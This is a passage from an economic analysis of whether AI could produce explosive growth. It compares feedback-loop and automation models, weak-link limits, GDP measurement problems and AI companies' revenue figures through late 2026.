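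A simplified calculation with the same condition shows how compute and output would change along such a path. It assumes that AI takes over all software research when algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year. Chips improve by 30 percent a year at first, and output would grow by 3 percent a year without AI. AI does 5 percent of the work in hardware research and production, the number of human researchers stays fixed, and doubling research effort doubles the speed of research. Investment in chips and other capital keeps pace with output, so the share of output invested in compute stays constant. The calculation leaves out general research, which has little effect on the result, and the extra compute that today's investment boom would still deliver.

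| Year | Algorithmic efficiency | Physical compute | Output | Output growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 12% |
| 2 | 28 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 700 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 4 | 260,000 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 44% |

The equations reach infinity a little after the fifth year. Until then, the three quantities grow at very different rates. Output more than doubles in four years, which would be unprecedented for the world economy, but algorithmic efficiency grows 100,000 times as much. Physical compute grows faster than output in every year shown, but more slowly than it does now. It grows by about 50 percent in the first year and 110 percent in the fourth, compared with 160 percent in the latest year of actual data. The gap between the growth rates of physical compute and output would therefore be narrower during this explosion than it is today,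 while the gap between effective compute and output would become enormous.

With full automation and a return to software research of one, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the stock of physical compute. If that stock stayed constant, algorithms would keep improving at a steady exponential rate. Their improvement accelerates because better chips and higher output increase the stock.

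How soon the explosion comes also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes historical growth rates as the conventional test for an explosion, but these rates show only the long-run return to research, and the same return is compatible with many different speeds. Suppose doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate some of each other's work. The return can still be one if the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly. But quadrupling compute would then only double the pace of software progress instead of quadrupling it, and the singularity would come later.

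The fourth-year figure for algorithmic efficiency is also doubtful, because it requires efficiency to double about every six weeks on average, which may be faster than research cycles allow.

Output growth is the least credible part of the calculation, which follows Davidson and colleagues in assuming that AI's share of the work can raise total output without limit, however little the remaining tasks improve. Recent data allow a rough check of that assumption. Compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so the AI workforce, as the model defines it, has been growing nearly eightfold a year. If AI did 5 percent of the world's work, this would add about 6 percentage points to annual economic growth, even before other capital expanded, but the whole world economy is growing by only about 3 percent a year.

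Either AI does far less than 5 percent of the work so far, or more AI labour adds much less to output than the model implies, or probably both. Davidson and colleagues agree that tasks only people can do may hold growth back, though in an extension of the model, automating new tasks fast enough offsets this.

### Would it make sense to invest a quarter of output?

A compute investment share of 25 percent seems less arbitrary when compared with Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model. In the loop Epoch AI describes, investment buys compute, compute trains and runs more capable AI, AI takes over tasks from people, and the higher output pays for further investment. Davidson and colleagues fix the shares of work that AI does, whereas GATE makes automation depend on compute and calculates how much investment would be best for the economy.

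*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that it would have been worth investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point even a few years sooner would justify a huge investment. By comparison, the five largest cloud companies spent $381 billion in 2025.

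Potlogea and Ho find that growth accelerates in the GATE model long before AI can do everything. Once AI can do 30 percent of all economically useful tasks, the economy may grow by more than 20 percent a year. They call growth "explosive" only when it exceeds 30 percent a year, which requires AI to be capable of 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These shares refer to the tasks AI could do, and the share it actually does might be lower.

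Potlogea and Ho's thresholds are higher than the 13 percent of Davidson and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable. Above 13 percent, growth would keep accelerating, perhaps very slowly at first, while Potlogea and Ho's thresholds are for growth to pass a particular rate. GATE also includes weak links, so its acceleration doesn't depend on leaving them out.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's predictions less extreme. They let AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, had investors expect a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and assumed that displaced workers could not move to other work. With all three changes, the modeled economy still grew by 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation. The first two changes alone reduced the best investment share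 from 24 to about 15 percent.

In these tests, the acceleration still occurs despite several plausible obstacles, but GATE's results conflict with basic facts about the present. Its default version predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They also couldn't fully explain why people invest so much less than the model's recommended amount. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will soon do physical work. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that investors may also see something important that the model leaves out.

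Some omissions bias GATE in the other direction. In the model, general technology doesn't improve, and software can't improve explosively unless the economy grows just as explosively. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is hard to justify being very confident that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says that GATE must still be calibrated with real-world data before it can make realistic predictions. GATE is most useful for showing that huge investment can be worthwhile if full automation is achievable, and much less useful for predicting when growth would accelerate.

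### One company's revenue or the whole economy

AI companies can buy more chips without explosive growth in the world economy if their revenue rises or investors expect it to. So in the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration with an economic loop, "output" can mean one company's revenue as well as GDP.

The condition adds up three channels. The first, the core loop, is the software loop. In a second channel, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third, the additional output pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. If the response of research effort to an input equals that input's share of research spending, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they calibrate the core loop, the condition can be written as

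q × u × v + z × (v + d) + q × v × z × m > 1

Here q is the return to research, u is the response of research effort to capability, v is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency or training compute, and d is the response of capability to data. The response of output to capability is z, and m is the share of research spending that goes to compute. If better AI has no effect on output, z is zero and only the core loop remains.

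Cunningham and colleagues don't calibrate the full condition, partly because the larger economic loops will be slower, but a rough calculation is possible. Their calibration of the core loop gives 0.56, with q at 1 and v at 6.5. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so m is about two-thirds. If we leave out data, the sum is 0.56 + 10.8 × z, which exceeds one if output rises by at least about 4 percent for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

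The response of GDP is far below that level. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years. At the recent pace of at least 10 index points a year, that is less than 0.03 percent per point. The response is much larger for AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year.

| Meaning of "output" | Rise per index point | Sum of the three channels |
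| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP, if the executives are right | Under 0.03% | 0.56 |
| Level needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 4% | 1 |
| Revenue that triples each year | 9–11% | 1.5–1.8 |

With these numbers, an AI company could already meet the condition through its own revenue, although the software loop is too weak to meet it alone and the effect on GDP is negligible. The calculation is generous because all of the increase in revenue is attributed to better models. Companies also gain revenue by hiring salespeople or when customers find new uses for existing models. If better models accounted for half the increase, the sum would be only slightly above one.

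It also assumes that a company can buy more compute without driving up the price. That is reasonable for one small buyer, but the rise in chip rents during 2026 shows that it doesn't hold for the whole industry.

A company can outgrow the economy only while customers and investors can keep moving money to it from other uses. Revenue that started at $30 billion and tripled every year would exceed $7 trillion after five years. The company-level loop can therefore explain rapid compute growth in the next few years without explosive GDP growth, but compute can't keep growing this way indefinitely unless the economy grows too.

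Current revenue doesn't strictly limit the labs' spending in the meantime, because outside investors fund most of it. If each new model raises investors' expectations, z could be larger than revenue implies. The loop would also be more fragile, because investors could stop funding the labs before the models stopped improving.

### Fifteen percent growth without an explosion

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's economists, takes a more conventional approach. For each of three scenarios, it assumes a path for what AI can do and how widely people use it, then calculates what would happen to the US economy by 2030. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

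| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |

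In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all work (50 percent of tasks, 60 percent of the time) and more than doubles productivity wherever it is used, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this outcome would probably require recursively self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

But Korinek and colleagues assume the results of recursive self-improvement, a steep rise in what AI can do, rather than modeling the process itself. The model has no separate category for compute, so compute doesn't drive output. Higher output affects investment in capital of all kinds, but it doesn't make AI more capable. Growth of 15 percent is therefore a temporary rate during a rapid transition, and it would fall again once AI had spread through the work it could do.

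The model includes one path from AI to faster research, but its effect is small. Society spends a fixed fraction of GDP on research in any given year, so when AI makes GDP a third larger, the research budget also grows by a third. With a long-run return of 0.35, close to the 0.32 that Davidson and colleagues use for general research, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger. Most of this gain takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI.

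The two models disagree about explosive growth mostly because only Davidson and colleagues let research improve the AI that does the research. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces workers in 27 percent of all tasks. If this automation affected only production, the sum in the explosion condition would be 0.27, far below the threshold. If AI also did 27 percent of software, hardware and general research, the sum would be 2.0, above the threshold. Anton Korinek worked on both models, and he and his colleagues say the innovation effects in the scenarios are likely a lower bound.

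According to Anthropic, more than one reviewer of the scenarios thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress, while others saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment. The model deliberately excludes feedback between research and AI capabilities, so its failure to produce explosive growth is not evidence against it. The model can still show how far conventional automation could raise growth before 2030 without that feedback.

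### If capital is slow to arrive

When AI replaces workers, companies need more capital, and the owners of existing capital can charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital eventually increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. They had little direct evidence for this number. A related study implied an increase of about 6 percent, which the study described as conservative, but they halved that figure because it concerned adjustments that take decades. They then repeated the extreme scenario with other values.

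| Extra capital for a 1% higher rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Capital stock compared with no AI | Net return on capital | Average wage compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +21.3% | +33.5% | 10.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +32.4% | +56.3% | 8.3% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +67.1% | 7.5% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +82.2% | 6.5% | +30.1% |

If capital is slow to arrive, the same AI adds 21.3 percent to GDP instead of the 32.4 percent in the main version. Part of the benefit goes to the owners of capital as higher returns, and the average wage falls below its level without AI. Chip rents likewise rise when demand suddenly increases.

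The lowest value may still be too high for compute in the first year or two. Korinek and colleagues treat capital as a single good, so in their model a shortage of chips can't hold back AI while offices and delivery vans are plentiful. A fixed supply of chips would probably reduce output in the early years of the extreme scenario by more than their test implies, unless better algorithms made up for it. They also don't link the return on capital to economic growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and they say that including this effect could raise the return substantially. Borrowing to build data centres would then cost more just as demand for compute rose.

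Even if the economy grew by 15 percent a year, it would not sustain the recent growth of compute for long. If the compute investment share stayed constant, purchases of new compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year by the growth identity, compared with 2.5-fold now. At GATE's 23 percent, they would grow 1.6-fold. In the simplified path to a singularity, output growth is still only 44 percent in the fourth year, about half the rate needed to sustain today's pace.

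## Why might output grow slowly while AI improves quickly?

Most work depends on many tasks, and AI doesn't speed up all of them. If AI did 30 percent of the economy's work in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, total output might rise by only about 43 percent. Much faster growth would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Economists and AI developers disagree mainly about how soon that could happen.

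### Unlimited output from some tasks

If AI could draw up building plans instantly and for free, and plans made up a tenth of the cost of a house, houses would become about a tenth cheaper. Further improvements in drawing plans would then achieve almost nothing, because people would still have to build the house.

How much this limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, v. If v is below one, every task is essential. Let s be the share of total costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over. If AI then does those tasks in unlimited amounts, total output rises by the factor

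(1/(1 − s))^(v/(1 − v))

The formula follows from the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. In that function, Y^(−k) is a weighted sum of the outputs of all tasks, each raised to the power −k, where Y is total output and k = (1 − v)/v. Because the exponent is negative, a task's term shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. The terms for AI's tasks initially make up a fraction s of the sum, so 1 − s of it remains when they shrink to zero. Solving for Y then gives the formula.

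With s at 0.3 and v at 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43 percent. Spread over a decade, that would add about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, and then the extra growth would stop. The table gives the factor for other values.

| Share of costs that AI takes over | v = 0.3 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
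| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 32 |

The result depends heavily on v. If v is 0.9, taking over 30 percent of costs would raise output 25-fold, and if v is 1, output has no upper limit.

The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their current tasks. If AI's tasks had employed 30 percent of workers, and all of them moved to the remaining tasks, the exponent would rise to 1/(1 − v). Output would then double instead of rising by 43 percent. Over a decade, that doubling is growth of 7.4 percent a year. This estimate is generous because it assumes that workers who move are as good at their new tasks as the people already doing them. But it shows that a weak-link economy can still grow quickly for a while if people can change jobs easily.

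### Seventy years of automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data since 1950 to estimate how much weak links have held back growth. In its model, either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving while people hardly improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

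They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at their historical rate. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.2 percent a year. Without new automation, 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared. The tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from better machines, so growth came mostly from automating more tasks.

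Jones and Tonetti set v, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower because some of the measured replacement comes from automating new tasks. The history of computers also supports a low value. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent. The formula implies that unlimited computing for the tasks computers already do would raise output by just 1.3 percent.

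The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's study is its measure of how many tasks firms have automated, which they got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic". If the tool overstates past automation, they attribute too much growth to automation.

In the projections, automation speeds up research as well as production, so more automation leads to more ideas, and more ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In a second version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers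 invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Weak links don't rule out rapid growth. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, largely because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes.

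### How fast would automation have to spread?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's method for measuring past automation but doubts that their model can forecast the effects of AI. In the model, each new idea improves productivity across all tasks, but real companies would aim their research at the weak links, where a breakthrough would be most valuable. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

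The most important of these objections is that research can be aimed at the weak links. When some tasks become almost free, the rest take up nearly all spending, and the reward for automating them grows. But a large reward doesn't guarantee success. Health care and education have been expensive for decades, and people still do most of the work in both.

Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold assumes that v equals one, which rules out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, each extra AI worker adds less to output than the last, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". Growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

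A simple weak-link economy shows how quickly. Let β be the share of equally important tasks that AI does, so people do 1 − β. One percent more AI labour keeps raising output by the same percentage if

growth of β/(1 − β) = (1 − v) × growth of the AI workforce

with both growth rates in logs and the number of people constant. The AI workforce, measured by compute and algorithmic efficiency, has been growing nearly eightfold a year. If AI did 5 percent of tasks at the start, its share would have to rise as follows.

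| Year | Share of tasks needed if v = 0.5 | Share needed if v = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 49% |
| 3 | 54% | 81% |
| 4 | 77% | 95% |

In later years, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 65 percent a year if v is 0.5, or by 77 percent if it is 0.3. During an explosion, the AI workforce would grow even faster, so automation would have to speed up too. A single essential task that AI could never do would eventually bring the ceiling back.

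AI research might be automated at this pace. As described earlier, Tadepalli estimated that software progress alone shrinks the share of AI research that only humans can do by 69 percent a year. Physical work is far below that pace. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. So fast automation could plausibly keep AI research accelerating while physical work held back the wider economy.

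The default setting in Potlogea and Ho's model corresponds to a v of about 0.6, which helps to explain how growth in the model can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. At that value, if AI takes over tasks that make up 30 percent of costs and the displaced workers move to other tasks, output rises about 2.4-fold. Over five years, that is nearly 20 percent a year. Output can therefore grow very fast for a few years even if there is a ceiling on its level, provided that automation is fast.

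### Better algorithms without a richer economy

Faster AI research may also do little for the tasks that matter most to the economy. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms improve both narrow capabilities, which help AI research, and broad ones, which raise output but don't help research. Whether algorithms keep accelerating therefore doesn't depend on broad capabilities.

Broad capabilities accelerate too only if the gains they get from better algorithms stay large enough. Suppose that making algorithms 1 percent better raises the pace of discovery by 1.2 percent, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1 percent gain weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Compared with the start, once algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient, they improve four times as fast in percentage terms, but broad capabilities improve only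 half as fast.

There is good reason to expect some weakening of this kind, because a business strategy or a way of calming a frightened patient is harder to check than a faster training method, and there is less data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues add that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

AI can get far in fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the signs that AI is speeding up research. The solution is a major achievement, but its direct effect on this year's GDP is close to zero.

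Research may speed up unevenly. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes scenarios by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors in which AI takes on the nonphysical work of science. Output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. Weak links would produce a gap like this if people still had to do the laboratory work. Imas and his co-authors also distinguish competence in single tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm. An AI could pass the first threshold years before the second.

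Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the split between narrow and broad acceleration is a simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to reach much of mathematics and programming, with real but very uneven effects on the economy. It could also spread to tasks that are harder to check. AI companies can also sell programming, so a narrow acceleration could still bring in money for more chips.

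In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is probably right for physical work and jobs that depend on trust, but it is less reassuring for programmers.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Unlike most sceptics, Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). They still consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related claim. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

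They recommend thinking about people's future incomes before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. If growth starts near today's 2 percent and rises gradually, it must later exceed 16.6 percent to reach the same level in the same time. This check is useful for forecasts of sustained growth but less useful for a short burst, because three years at 15 percent would make an economy only about 50 percent larger.

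Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. When machines replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer limits output, and investment no longer runs into sharply diminishing returns. But they object that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold at once.

For output to grow quickly, automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. The cost of robots is the obvious difficulty. Anthropic finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

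Double-digit growth may be possible without robots. If v is 0.5 and displaced workers can move freely between jobs, AI would have to take over about 38 percent of all work within a decade to produce 10 percent growth a year. Anthropic's figures imply that language models could affect at least 46 percent of working time without robots. But AI can affect many tasks that it can't yet do alone, and many displaced office workers would have to retrain for physical jobs. The case for fast growth would be stronger if AI designed and built much cheaper robots, but that would take longer.

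For output to grow quickly, people must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If they spend the money they save on things AI can't produce in quantity, such as land or another person's attention, automated goods shrink as a share of the economy, and further progress in making them adds little to growth. This has happened with computers since 2000. AI may differ because it can replace workers as well as assist them, so money that now pays wages could pay for AI instead. A paper summarised in the newsletter Import AI makes this distinction and puts American spending on compute at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. That rise is consistent with AI taking a growing share, but spending on computers also rose quickly in the 1990s before its share of income fell.

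Firms will invest in producing more only if they expect to sell enough of it to justify the investment. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline once automation deprives its customers of their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why firms might automate anyway. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but its competitors bear most of the loss in spending. In their model, firms therefore lay off more workers than is best even for the firms' owners, stronger competition can make the problem worse, and a tax on automation could correct it.

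Money that a firm stops paying in wages becomes lower prices or higher profits, and the owners can spend those profits or invest them in more data centres. Demand falls short only if people save more than firms want to invest. In an AI boom, firms want to invest a great deal, so weak demand seems more likely to slow the transition than to prevent fast growth. The problem would be more serious if layoffs came much faster than new investment or government support.

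Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. Weak links make such attacks more serious, because damage to one essential part of the economy can stop the rest. Jones mentions attacks on the financial system and on virology laboratories. But attacks would have to cost about $1.6 trillion of output in a single year to pull American growth down from 15 to 10 percent, and a recovery the next year would raise that year's growth. Precautions could cost more than the attacks if banks, hospitals and power companies refused to let AI agents use their systems.

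Finally, rapid economic growth is assumed to require AI to automate research and so make technology improve explosively. The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is fairly strong, but other fields need laboratories, clinical trials and factories. A better objection is that double-digit growth may not require explosive technological improvement. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth for a year without any feedback from research to AI capabilities, although sustaining such growth for decades might require that feedback.

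If each of the five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding, and they were independent, all five would hold 17 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because AI good enough to automate most research would also help to build robots, create new products and defend computer networks. The chance of all five holding would therefore be above 17 percent. At least the assumption about research may also be unnecessary for a short burst of growth. Moll and Imas's case is strongest against double-digit growth that starts within a few years and lasts.

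Other work gives some support to both sides. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. RAND, a research organisation, simulated economies in which AI only assists people and others in which it can replace them completely. Replacement added 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average, and 2.6 points in the median simulation. RAND treats these results as an upper bound because it assumes that advanced AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully. Even so, the average gain is closer to Moll and Imas's baseline than to an explosion.

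### Adoption and productivity so far

Firms are adopting AI quickly but not yet using it much. Carollo and colleagues, who work at the US Federal Reserve, find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on total productivity appears small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase seems to come from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually, and think most of the transition is still ahead.

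The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) don't expect a dramatic change soon. The gain in output they forecast comes to less than 0.3 percent a year. They know their own plans well, but they may be poor judges of what AI will be able to do in 2029. A survey of existing firms also misses new companies that organise all their work around AI.

Conventional forecasts are somewhat higher than the executives' expectations. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) quotes OECD estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if they adopt it as fast as mobile phones and its abilities expand. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2023, so the highest estimate would roughly triple that rate. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates that AI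 will add less than 0.1 points a year (Daron Acemoglu) or 0.7 points a year (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel) to total factor productivity growth over the next decade.

Layoffs suggest faster change than the productivity figures do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. American employers cited AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the first nine months of 2026, more than any other reason. But employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers.

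This evidence is too weak to settle what happens if AI becomes much more capable. Most of Carollo and colleagues' analysis dates from June 2026, and productivity data arrive late. The evidence does show that AI has already improved enormously without a visible jump in output. Either weak links or slow adoption would produce this pattern.

### Falling prices and missing gains

Official statistics could also miss some of the effect. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If a good becomes so cheap that people spend less on it overall, its weight falls while its output grows rapidly.

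Suppose AI services account for 1 percent of all spending. If their price falls by 99 percent, people use ten times as much, and nothing else changes, spending on AI services falls by 90 percent. Measured growth depends on which prices statisticians use.

| Prices used to value output | Growth in real GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Prices before the fall | 9% |
| Prices after the fall | 0.09% |
| Chained prices, updated continuously | 0.9% |

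American statisticians switched from a fixed year's prices to chained prices in 1996, partly because computer prices were falling so fast. In this example, unlimited AI services would raise output by only 1 percent. The chained result is close to that weak-link ceiling, so the small figure is not simply a mistake. People use AI for their most important questions first, and the answers they add when the price falls are worth less to them.

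Statisticians can understate output growth when they miss a fall in price. Suppose a family used to pay a lawyer $300 to write a letter and now gets an equally good one from a $20 chatbot subscription. If statisticians treat the chatbot as a cheaper legal service, they record the same output at a lower price. If they treat it as a separate new product, legal output falls by $300 and chatbot output rises by $20, so GDP appears to shrink. The lawyer may use the freed time to produce something else, but the statistics still omit the family's gain from the cheaper letter.

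Statisticians can also miss AI output inside companies. The IMF (2026) points out that firms often record the cost of training a model as a current expense, although the model may earn money for years. GDP then includes less investment than if the firm had spent the same amount on a machine.

The difference between spending and output is already large for AI. According to the paper Import AI describes, American spending on compute grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while computing capacity more than tripled each year. AI output adjusted for quality grew even faster. Adding all of that growth to GDP would be wrong, because the thousandth chatbot answer would count as much as the first. But if AI output becomes a close substitute for human work, people may value the extra output more than they valued extra computing in the past.

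### Data centres first, productivity later

GDP can also overstate how useful AI is, since building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevao (2026) reports that American investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and says GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, also describes AI investment as a significant boost to growth.

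Spending on data centres raised GDP, but that doesn't mean AI had made workers more productive. The net boost was also small, at about 0.3 percent of GDP in Furman's simulation. The productivity gains come later, once the data centres are running and firms have learned to reorganise their work around AI.

Growth may not stay steady as its source shifts from AI investment to AI-driven productivity. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the capital expenditure of the five largest builders rises by about 1 percent of American GDP in 2027. If it then stopped rising, it would add nothing to growth in 2028. To replace that contribution, AI would have to add a percentage point to productivity growth, which is near the top of the OECD's range. Imports reduce the gap, since they cancelled more than half of the boost from AI spending in early 2026. Even so, GDP growth could slow in the same year that AI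 began to make the economy more productive.

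## How fast could AI companies' revenue grow?

AI companies' revenue could grow faster than the economy for several more years by taking money that now goes to workers and other firms. Revenue can't triple every year for long, because after about four years it would equal a quarter of today's American GDP. Self-improving AI would be more useful to customers, but competition could let customers keep most of the benefit, so revenue growth could slow even as AI improves faster.

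### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in about three months at the start of 2026. Epoch AI calculated that tripling every quarter would mean 80-fold growth in a year, and called that almost certainly unsustainable. The earlier figures in the table come from Willison (2026) and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The later ones come from The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026), TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

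| Date | Anthropic's revenue run rate |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| March | $19 billion |
| Early April | $30 billion |
| May | $47 billion |
| End of July | Over $65 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion |

Run rates are a noisy guide to growth. Anthropic's rose by about 9 percent in August and September together, then by 14 percent in October alone. It would grow 1.7-fold in a year at the slower pace and nearly fivefold at October's.

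Quarterly revenue is steadier. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

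Much of Anthropic's revenue growth has come from existing customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Few companies can raise their AI budgets ninefold two years in a row, so Anthropic will need many more large customers to keep growing this fast. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year.

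OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders blamed the weak debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who hadn't increased their spending.

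Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, much higher than later reports put it. That is hard to reconcile with sales of $10 billion in the quarter then ending. If monthly sales grew steadily at the quarter's pace, the last month's run rate was around $45 billion, which fits the later reports much better.

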